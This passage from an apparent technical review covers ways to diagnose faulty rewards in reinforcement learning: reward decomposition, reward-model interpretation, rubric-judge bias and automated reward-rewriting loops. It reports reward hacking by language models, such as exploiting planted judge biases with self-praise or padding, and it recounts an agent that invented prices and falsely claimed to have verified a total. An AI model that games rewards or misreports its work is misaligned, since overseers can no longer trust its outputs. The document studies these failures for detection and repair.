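When a reward has twenty terms, the list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). If d is the total size of the negative differences, the positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than d. The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why MSX⁺ needs all its members. If v is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member, MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v. For the circling agent, d is 1, so MSX⁺ contains just the step bonus. Removing it leaves v = 0, so MSX⁻ contains the goal reward.

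The minimal sufficient explanation, MSX⁺, contains just enough positive terms to outweigh the negative ones, which can be more or fewer terms than the designer must delete to change the agent's choice. With two bonuses of 0.008 per move, each has a difference of 0.79, too small to outweigh the goal reward by itself. MSX⁺ therefore contains both, although deleting either one would stop the circling. With two bonuses of 0.02, each has a difference of 1.98, which is enough by itself. MSX⁺ then contains only one of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, and deleting that one would leave the agent circling. For a first guess at the repair, the designer can take the full list and remove positive terms until the rest no longer outweigh the negative ones.

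Accurate estimates do settle one problem that defeated the rankings based on logs. Potential-based shaping can pay an idle agent 0.1 on every step without making idleness more attractive, and a log makes that term look guilty. Its decomposed value, however, is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, because the later potentials cancel out. The difference between any two actions is therefore zero, and the explanation clears the term. (As before, this assumes that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.)

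In Juozapaitis and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments, a simulated spacecraft earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing, with shaping rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the pad. The shaping terms almost entirely governed the trained agent's decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most. If the estimates were right, that shaping can't have been the harmless kind. But the agent landed safely and consistently, so a term can dominate an agent's decisions without causing any failure.

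### Estimates that don't match the policy

Learning each term's estimate independently gives misleading values. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent moves its estimate for an action towards the reward it received plus γ times the value of the best next action. Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), an earlier method, does this separately for each term, using the next action that is best for that term alone. For the circling agent, the bonus estimate would then be calculated as if the agent circled forever, and the goal estimate as if it came straight back to the goal. Turning away would seem worth 2.00 + 0.98 = 2.98, which no policy can earn. The difference on the goal reward would shrink from −1 to −0.02, hiding almost all of the goal reward the agent gives up.

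Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a grid world. An HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into the wall until the episode ended. Its estimates included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, although taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Their own method picks the next action a⁺ with the highest total, and moves every Q_c towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

All the estimates then describe the same policy, and they provably converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though the network version came close to the true values in the grid world.

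A third method, based on the SARSA algorithm, learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. Its estimates may therefore include penalties for mistakes that the trained agent never makes.

In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA also estimated large positive values for terms that can only be penalties. They traced these values to the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. It had introduced small errors early in training, and later updates amplified them. Such an error would be hard to notice in a single combined estimate.

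### Decomposition in actor-critic agents

Those agents chose from a short list of actions. Robots usually need continuous ones, such as joint torques, and designers often train them with actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a three-step recipe for adding decomposition:

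1. Give the critic one output for each reward term.
2. Train each output on its own term, using the method's existing update rule.
3. Add the outputs together and train the actor on the total as before.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC) and compared the results on eight simulated control tasks. The plain version did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Suppose one critic estimates 3 and 1 for two terms and the other estimates 1 and 2. The totals are 4 and 3, but taking the lower estimate for each term gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is too low. They instead took every estimate from the critic with the lower total. They also added CAGrad, a technique for training one network on several conflicting objectives. With both changes, the decomposed agents did slightly better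 than SAC overall, though their scores varied more. Without CAGrad, the decomposed agents did worse than all the other versions on Ant, a simulated walking robot.

MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each term's influence on a decision. Ideally, this would be the distance between the action of the best policy for the full reward and the action of the best policy for the reward without that term. Since that requires retraining, they approximate it by asking how removing the term from the critic's total would change the direction in which training pushes the action:

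influence of c ∝ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐ(Q − Q_c)‖ = ‖∇ₐQ_c‖

The right-hand side is how steeply the term's estimate changes as the action changes, so a term that gives the same large reward whatever the agent does has no influence. A drawback of the approximation is that if two terms favour opposite changes to the action and the agent has chosen the best compromise, their slopes cancel and both get the same influence.

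The paper describes three faults that these tools exposed. The first was in Lunar Lander, where the estimate for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps before it gives this reward, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime. The estimates improved when the agent could also observe how long the craft had been motionless. The second fault was that the estimate for the crash penalty was sometimes positive, the same sort of error that Juozapaitis and colleagues had found. Forcing this estimate to stay negative made the estimates easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent.

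Only the third was a fault in the reward. A two-legged robot that had to cross difficult ground received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had more influence than the reward, and the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues then trained new agents with the penalty's weight rising gradually from 0.01 to 1. These agents made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 training updates, in a comparison with ten runs. Counting how often each term was active would have been misleading, because a robot that stands still never receives the penalty for falling.

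This is good evidence that decomposition can identify a harmful term, because the researchers tested the diagnosis by retraining. But the agents with the original penalty also learned to walk well eventually, so the penalty had only slowed them down. Its influence also fell as the agents improved, so someone who examined only the finished agents could have missed it.

### What people learn from the estimates

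Several studies have tested whether people can use these estimates, usually drawn as a bar for each term. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which of four objects it would attack at each of 14 points. One group saw reward bars after each prediction. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the estimates. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions.

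Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). But no explanation consistently improved predictions. At three of the 14 points, the group with both kinds did worst and the control group did best, apparently because the two together were too much to take in.

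The result closest to debugging concerns an error that nobody had planted. The agent had learned with SARSA, which let it attack friendly units at random while exploring, so its value estimates included heavy penalties for harming friends, even for many attacks on enemies. Eight participants noticed the error. All eight had seen reward bars, which suggests the bars helped, but they were a small share of the people who saw them.

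In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) set a task closer to identifying reward terms. They trained agents with different reward weights and asked people which of two terms each agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. They ran two online studies, one on a driving game with 127 participants and one on Pacman with 159. Half the conditions included reward bars. Participants saw scenes chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the agent's choice matters most.

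Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. The clearest figures come from a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 26% |
| Random scenes with reward bars | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with reward bars | 55% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so people without the bars did worse than chance. The groups with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, which if anything makes the improvement more impressive. Septon and colleagues learned the estimates with HRA, the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues criticize. HRA agents act on the sum of those estimates, so the bars showed why each agent chose as it did, but not necessarily what reward it would later receive.

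*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added a display of where the agent's second-choice action would have led. In both of the paper's studies, people ranked an agent's preferences better with this display and the reward bars together than with either alone.

Identifying a whole reward function is harder. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four rewards a Ms. Pacman agent had trained on. With a forecast of the total reward at each of the next 40 steps, they chose correctly 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most of that gain came from the one agent whose rewards were negative. With videos of the agent in similar situations, they chose correctly 53.0% of the time. Participants were often overconfident,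 so a designer's confidence that they understand an agent is poor evidence that their diagnosis is correct.

A forecast that separates reward by both term and time step might do better than this one, which separated it only by time step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes how to compute such a combined forecast. For the circling agent, it would show a reward of 0.02 from the bonus at every future step and none from the goal.

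### Why the estimates can't replace retraining

All these estimates describe what will happen under the agent's current policy. Consider an agent that currently walks to the goal, and so would come straight back after turning away once. The difference on the step bonus is then +0.04 and on the goal reward −0.02, compared with +1.98 and −1 for the agent that circles. The reward is the same in both cases. (The small positive total is still a useful warning, since it shows that training will push this agent towards delay.)

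MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that changing the weights in the sum doesn't show how a policy trained on the new weights would behave. For the circling agent, removing the bonus from the sum leaves only the goal estimates, which are zero for every action except stepping onto the goal. The agent would wander at random until it happened to be next to the goal. An agent retrained without the bonus could learn to walk straight there. It could also learn nothing, if it had needed the bonus to explore, and the old agent's estimates don't show which would happen.

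Changing the weights after training can still be a useful way to control an agent. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) tested this on Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. The researchers trained an agent only to win, but had it learn a separate value estimate for a reward given for successful lies. They then varied the weight on lying and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. Negative weights cut lying to near zero with little effect on the win rate. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies and it won less often.

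The weight on lying was zero throughout training, so the lies that a negative weight later suppressed can't have come from a reward for lying. The agent lied because lying helped it win. The only responsible term was the reward for winning, which a designer could hardly delete. Adding a penalty was the sensible fix, and Keane and colleagues showed that it can work without retraining, even though the agent can't adapt the rest of its play.

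Shapley values still depend on the current policy. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, examined studies that had used them to divide a trained agent's value prediction among the features of the state. In one of their examples, an agent on a small grid should go north from every square. The predicted return for going north is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones, an average of 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction from 8.5 to 8, so the vertical position gets a share of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn the same return without knowing its position, so the share explains only the prediction, not the agent's behaviour or performance. A later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), explains behaviour, outcomes and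 predictions separately.

Beechey and colleagues divide credit among state features, but the problem is even clearer for reward terms. With the policy fixed, adding term c to any set of other terms changes the estimate by exactly Q_c. The average over all orders is therefore also Q_c, so the Shapley calculation returns the numbers the designer started with. Unlike the earlier Shapley shares, which were based on failure rates after retraining, these shares can't include the effects of terms acting together, because the policy doesn't change when terms are added.

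Some agents have no suitable value estimates to read. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the approach works best with training methods that learn Q-values, and that estimates are less closely tied to decisions when the policy learns directly from returns. Much of the reinforcement learning used on language models trains the policy directly from returns.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

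None of these user studies asked anyone to fix an agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would. It gives a language-model coding agent a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, such as reward decomposition. The coding agent can read the source code, run experiments, use the method as often as its budget allows, and retrain. The score depends on how well the repaired agent performs:

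score = (repaired − broken) / (original − broken)

where "original" is the performance of the agent without the fault, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 2, the original 10 and the repaired one 8, the score is 0.75. Each method gets credit only for its improvement over a coding agent that has no explanation method. Another control tells the coding agent what the fault is, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in carrying out the repair.

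The paper presents a design but no results. Rachum and colleagues leave the pilot run to a follow-up, which doesn't appear to have come out as of early December 2026.

The design suits reward debugging because the coding agent can test a diagnosis by retraining. It also accepts any repair that works, unlike benchmarks that list only one correct answer. Several of the planned faults are in the reward. In a grid with large and small treasures, for example, one fault cuts the large treasure's reward from 10 to 1.5. Another fault lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3 without changing the rewards.

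Reward decomposition might lead a coding agent to confuse those two faults. Under the second fault, a large treasure four moves away is worth 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27, so its estimated value is low even though its reward is correct. An agent that looked only at the estimates might raise the treasure's reward and leave the discount factor unchanged. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by reporting a real symptom that isn't the cause. They cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark for finding hidden problems in language models, where tools that did well in standalone tests often failed to help an AI investigator.

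## Finding the fault in learned reward models and rubric judges

Deleting, reweighting and decomposing reward terms all require a list of terms, which many rewards for language models don't have. A learned reward model is a neural network, usually trained on human preferences, that gives a whole response a single score. A rubric lists its criteria, but the judge that applies them is a language model, and its scores may also reflect preferences that aren't in the rubric. For example, OpenAI's Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins, which nobody had asked for.

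Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + B + noise

where B is the combined effect of all the judge's biases. If B were a line of code, the designer could delete it and retrain. But the biases are spread through the judge's weights, nobody can measure true quality directly, and the designer sees only the total. Switching to another judge replaces one unknown B with another.

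### Saliency maps on learned rewards

In an early attempt to interpret reward networks, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps to show which parts of an image most affected the predicted reward. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply such methods to reward functions.

Michaud and colleagues began with a grid world in which the goal appears in one of two corners and the agent earns 1 for covering it. They trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move. Saliency maps showed that the output depended almost entirely on the second image, even though the obvious way to calculate the reward is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. They guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever it detected no goal in the second image, since an agent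 standing on the goal hides it. They tested this with hand-made images. The network output about 1 when they erased the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and about 0 when the agent covered one of two goals.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display. The network could predict the reward just by detecting a change in the score. In Breakout, the score updates one step too late for this to work, and the most salient region was the ball.

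These faults mattered less than one might expect. Agents trained on the faulty grid reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with two goals, where the network's outputs were badly wrong. In Seaquest, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, against 1,746 for one trained on the true reward. The learned reward did relatively better when its most salient feature, the score display, was removed: the scores were then 540 and 934.

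Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every output but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states is a small change that could completely alter the agent's behaviour. A designer can therefore use a saliency map to see what a reward may depend on, but still has to find out whether that dependence causes the failure. In the grid world, the dependence would cause a failure if some object made all the goals disappear, because the learned reward would then send the agent to that object.

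### A judge with a known bias

Wang and colleagues made the problem easier to study by planting the fault themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

J = J_clean + α·b

J_clean is an ordinary rubric judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response contains one chosen feature and to 0 if not. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the feature is worth half of a perfect score.

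They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. They planted four biases in separate runs on each dataset. The biases favoured particular words, warm closing phrases (tone), praise of the response itself, and a rigid structure (format). Six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias produced reward hacking.

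| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset of hacking (training step) | Range of onset estimates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
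| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

The onset is the first step at which the average gap between J and J_clean and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the planted feature both pass their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset. The feature adds 0.5 to a response's score, so an average gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of responses contain it. Neither measure requires the clean score to fall, although it fell or levelled off in the hacked runs.

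Because the bias is a separate term, a designer can train a model without it, an ablation that isn't possible with an ordinary judge. On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7, a model trained with the clean judge scored 33.3, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets with an odds ratio, measured over the first 60 training steps. It is the odds that a good response contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor response does. If 20% of good responses and 30% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7) = 0.58. Training for quality makes the feature more common when the ratio is high, so the model soon starts to receive the bonus, but discourages the feature when the ratio is low.

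The table fits this explanation fairly well, but a follow-up experiment doesn't. Wang and colleagues retrained two of the settings with other values of α and write that a lower ratio still went with a later onset, but their figures show the reverse. With α = 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) but started much earlier, at step 133 instead of 316. The same happened with α = 1.0, where the ratios were 0.87 and 0.95 and the onsets were 70 and 262. Some features may start late because they are rare at first, which the odds ratio doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two settings with no hacking.

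Wang and colleagues have better evidence about what happens after the onset. In five of the six runs, the planted feature spread quickly. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the value of α. When they asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the required format 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time. A model can apparently be slow to exploit a large bonus if the behaviour is difficult for it.

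### Finding the hack from the training logs

A designer with an ordinary judge can't see b, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses what a designer would have: the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics at each training step. The agent compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it was at the steps between, and narrows down when it began.

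On the six hacked runs, the better version of this agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the VerInstruct format run, where the onset was gradual. Four of the agent's six answers fell within the range of onset estimates, and the other two were five and six steps early. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, flagged nothing in three of the six runs. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run.

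Knowing when the hacking began helps a designer choose a checkpoint to go back to, but to repair the judge they need to know what it was rewarding. Wang and colleagues list each agent's description of the shortcut but don't score the descriptions. Their own agent described the HealthBench tone bias as "meta-commentary padding" and the HealthBench word bias as "length inflation", though it did cite the phrase "feel free" as evidence for the second. A general coding agent running on Claude Sonnet came much closer to the planted features, calling them "conversational-close injection" and "feel-free-to-ask tail boilerplate". It described the planted feature recognizably in all six runs, even though its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 45 steps on average, so the best agent for dating a hack may not be the best for identifying it.

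These runs were also easier than a real investigation because each had one strong bias, while an ordinary judge may have many weak ones. All six contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise a false alarm on a run without it. J_clean also comes from a language model with its own biases. In a check of 24 sampled steps, J_clean differed by an average of 0.095 from two researchers' scores.

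### Reconstructing the reward from the trained model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from a finished model. Their method needs only responses from the model before and after reinforcement learning. It assumes that training maximized the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then makes each response more or less likely according to its reward, which means that

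R(x, y) = β log [π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π gives the probability of the response, and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and training made a padded answer four times as likely and a concise answer half as likely, the padded answer's reward must have been higher than the concise answer's by log 8, or about 2.1.

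Beigi and colleagues train a new reward network instead of calculating these probabilities. Given one response from the trained model and four from the original, the network is trained to identify the trained model's response. The scores that do this best are the log ratios above, apart from the constant.

The result is another neural network, but its last step is a weighted sum of its internal activations. Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The score then becomes

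R = Σ ωᵢfᵢ + constant

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is its weight. This has the same form as a hand-written reward, so the designer again has terms to inspect and delete. To find the terms linked to hacking, Beigi and colleagues collect responses that they already know to be hacked. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on those responses and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal.

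By three measures, the reconstruction was close to the original in tests on five reward models whose scores could be checked. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both rated the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean they were equally good.

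The evidence on hacking is less complete. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features' total contribution ranked a random hacked response above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the score that the model had trained on. Beigi and colleagues also claim over 90% precision in identifying hacking, but the closest figure in their results is an average precision of 0.78 to 0.84.

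The flagged features make sense to a reader. For a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 features were flagged, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fall into the categories of needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding.

Beigi and colleagues then deleted the flagged features from the reward and trained the model further. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 10.8%. Penalizing the features instead of deleting them cut refusals to 8.2%, though penalties can also shift hacking into forms that the features don't detect. The deletion tests the diagnosis, but it lacks a control. Deleting the same number of unflagged features would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

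The method also assumes that training found roughly the best policy for the reward. If it didn't, the reconstructed reward describes what the model learned, which may differ from what the reward model scored highly. The method therefore can't distinguish a bad reward from bad learning, whereas the Optimization Verification test can.

The other main assumption is that someone has already noticed the hacking and labelled 100 to 500 examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unexpected hacks. The choice of examples also matters, because the method separates clean features from hacked ones by correlation, much as a Tarantula score does. If most of the hacked examples were about medicine, ordinary medical features might pass the threshold for hacked features. The paper's significance test compares the hacked examples with random ones, so it would not catch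 this.

### Criteria that the judge passes too easily

With a rubric, the designer can check the judge one criterion at a time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so developers don't normally train with it.

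For the largest model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Late in training, the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected 40% of all medical criteria and 37% of all science criteria. The opposite error never exceeded 3.1%.

Those shares partly reflect a lenient judge, since the medical scores were already 29 points apart before the gap widened to 44. Yang and colleagues base their case for hacking on the change in scores, because a judge that is always equally lenient can't make one score fall while the other rises. They point out that a stronger judge whose mistakes depend on the model's style could. To locate the fault, a designer could calculate the share of over-credited answers for each criterion before and after training, then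 inspect the criteria where it rose most.

Yang and colleagues suspect that generic criteria such as "well-organized" are at fault, because they recur across many prompts and one template can satisfy them everywhere. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science questions, every answer reached the length limit.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the responses compared for a given prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. Dropping about half the criteria raised the score that the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Over-crediting fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, so most of it remained.

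Training on random subsets of the criteria resembles the randomized design for finding a faulty term, but every subset trains the same model. This reduces the influence of any one criterion without identifying which one caused the unwanted behaviour.

Near-duplicate criteria make it harder to remove the reward for a behaviour by dropping criteria at random. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which improved the results for every model size in both subjects. A designer who wants to ablate criteria should group similar ones first for the same reason.

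### When the fault is in the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines a failure that no single criterion causes. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, its scores on this kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its scores on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

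A rubric can favour the worse answer even when every criterion is reasonable, because easy criteria can make up for a hard one. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that does this and meets four other criteria scores 0.5. An answer that omits it and meets eight others scores 0.8.

To test this, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. They also tried several changes that left the sum in place. The scores are averages over three seeds:

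| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Ordinary rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |

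This is strong evidence that summing the scores contributes to the problem, because the criteria in the fifth and sixth rows are identical to those in the second. But grouping them recovered only about a third of the loss, and every trained model in the table still did worse on the physicians' criteria than the untrained one. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups, so the wording mattered there too.

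Deleting criteria one at a time would probably not reveal this fault, since many easy criteria can compensate for the same hard one. A cheaper test from the same study can. Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

- Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Paraphrasing the answer added about 1 point.
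- Recommending a needless, high-risk test added 0.3 points.
- Deleting the most important advice cost 0.9 points.

The paraphrase shows how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. Compared with that baseline, removing the key advice barely changed the reward, while name-dropping raised it considerably. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, naming an item no longer raised the score. These edits resemble mutations in software testing, but they change the response instead of the reward, so they require only more calls to the judge. They can test only shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

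The study also shows that whether training appears to have failed can depend heavily on the judge. The researchers asked two other language models to choose between answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the untrained model's answers. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. If the first judge's preferences defined failure, there would be no fault to look for in the science reward.

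### Missing criteria and other explanations

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (Mahmoud et al., May 2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. The two explanations are compatible, since a rubric can both add up its criteria badly and omit necessary ones.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for criteria missing from a rubric before training begins. One language model writes a response that should satisfy the whole rubric but contains a serious defect. If the response gets full marks and an independent judge confirms the defect, the rubric has a gap. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. After up to seven rounds of finding and fixing such gaps, the rubrics identified the better of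 two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written directly from the question. This approach can find omissions, which methods based on deletion can't, but a model in training may discover gaps that the model writing the flawed responses misses.

A suspiciously high score may have a cause other than reward hacking. *AgentOmnia* (2026), by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a system for training tool-using agents in which a language model sorts suspicious high-reward runs into reward hacking, judge failures, environment errors and rubrics that are too permissive. The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different repair. For example, tightening a rubric won't fix a broken tool, and even a better judge will pass a bad answer if the rubric allows it.

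In one of the team's examples, an agent planning purchases invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and falsely claimed to have verified the total. In another, an agent choosing suppliers found the best plan and claimed it was optimal without checking the alternatives or proving that it could ignore them. The second case is harder to classify because the plan was correct even though the claim was unsupported. A rubric that required proof would have caught the problem.

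The team doesn't report how many runs fell into each category or how often the sorting was correct. A designer could check a label before acting on it by having a stronger judge grade the same run against the same rubric, or by fixing the suspected environment error and replaying the agent's actions.

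## Loops that rewrite the reward after a failed run

Once a designer suspects that part of the reward is causing the unwanted behaviour, someone still has to change the reward, train a new agent and check the result. Most designers do this by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were suboptimal.

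A refinement loop automates this work. It trains an agent, summarizes what happened, and passes the summary to a language model or another learning system, which revises the reward. The loop then trains again with the revised reward. The rewriter's ability to identify the faulty term depends partly on what the summary contains, which varies a lot between loops.

### Eureka and reward reflection

Several later loops build on Eureka, which works as follows:

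1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each candidate, with many agents training in parallel.
3. A fitness function scores each trained agent on the task itself, for example by how often it succeeds. Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best agent.
4. GPT-4 reads that reward and a summary of its training run, and writes 16 revised versions.

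Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, which makes 400 candidate rewards.

GPT-4 cannot tell from the fitness score alone which term to change. Eureka therefore requires every reward function to return its terms separately as well as their sum. It records the value of each term at intervals during training, along with the fitness, and turns these numbers into text. Ma and colleagues call this "reward reflection". They add that the same reward can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another, so it helps to see how well the algorithm does on each term.

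For the circling agent, the summary would show the step bonus rising during training while the goal reward and the fitness stayed near zero. GPT-4 could easily guess that the bonus was too large. But the summary does not reveal the influence of a penalty that the agent has learned to avoid, because the penalty appears only as a row of zeros. The episode logs discussed earlier have the same limitation, but value decomposition does not.

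A reward that Ma and colleagues print to illustrate GPT-4's revisions shows another way the numbers can mislead. The task is to turn an object with a robot hand. GPT-4 added a penalty for turning it faster than 0.5, in the simulator's units, with the formula

penalty = exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) if the speed is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

This penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object turns faster, to only 0.08 at a speed of 1. A value near zero in the summary could therefore mean that the object was turning either slowly or much too fast.

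Eureka's final rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. This is good evidence that the search finds effective rewards, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 can identify a faulty term, because a loop that tries 16 revisions and keeps the best can improve even if most of its diagnoses are wrong.

### Adding video of the agent

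Two agents can earn the same fitness by doing different things. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With a reward written by Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The task counted as a success, and the reward statistics didn't show the problem.

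Other researchers had already added images to Eureka's loop. According to Lee and colleagues, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper on a racing game, uses a vision-language model (which interprets images as well as text) to filter out unsafe candidates. Lee and colleagues object that such filters can detect bad behaviour but give the rewriter little guidance on how to change the reward.

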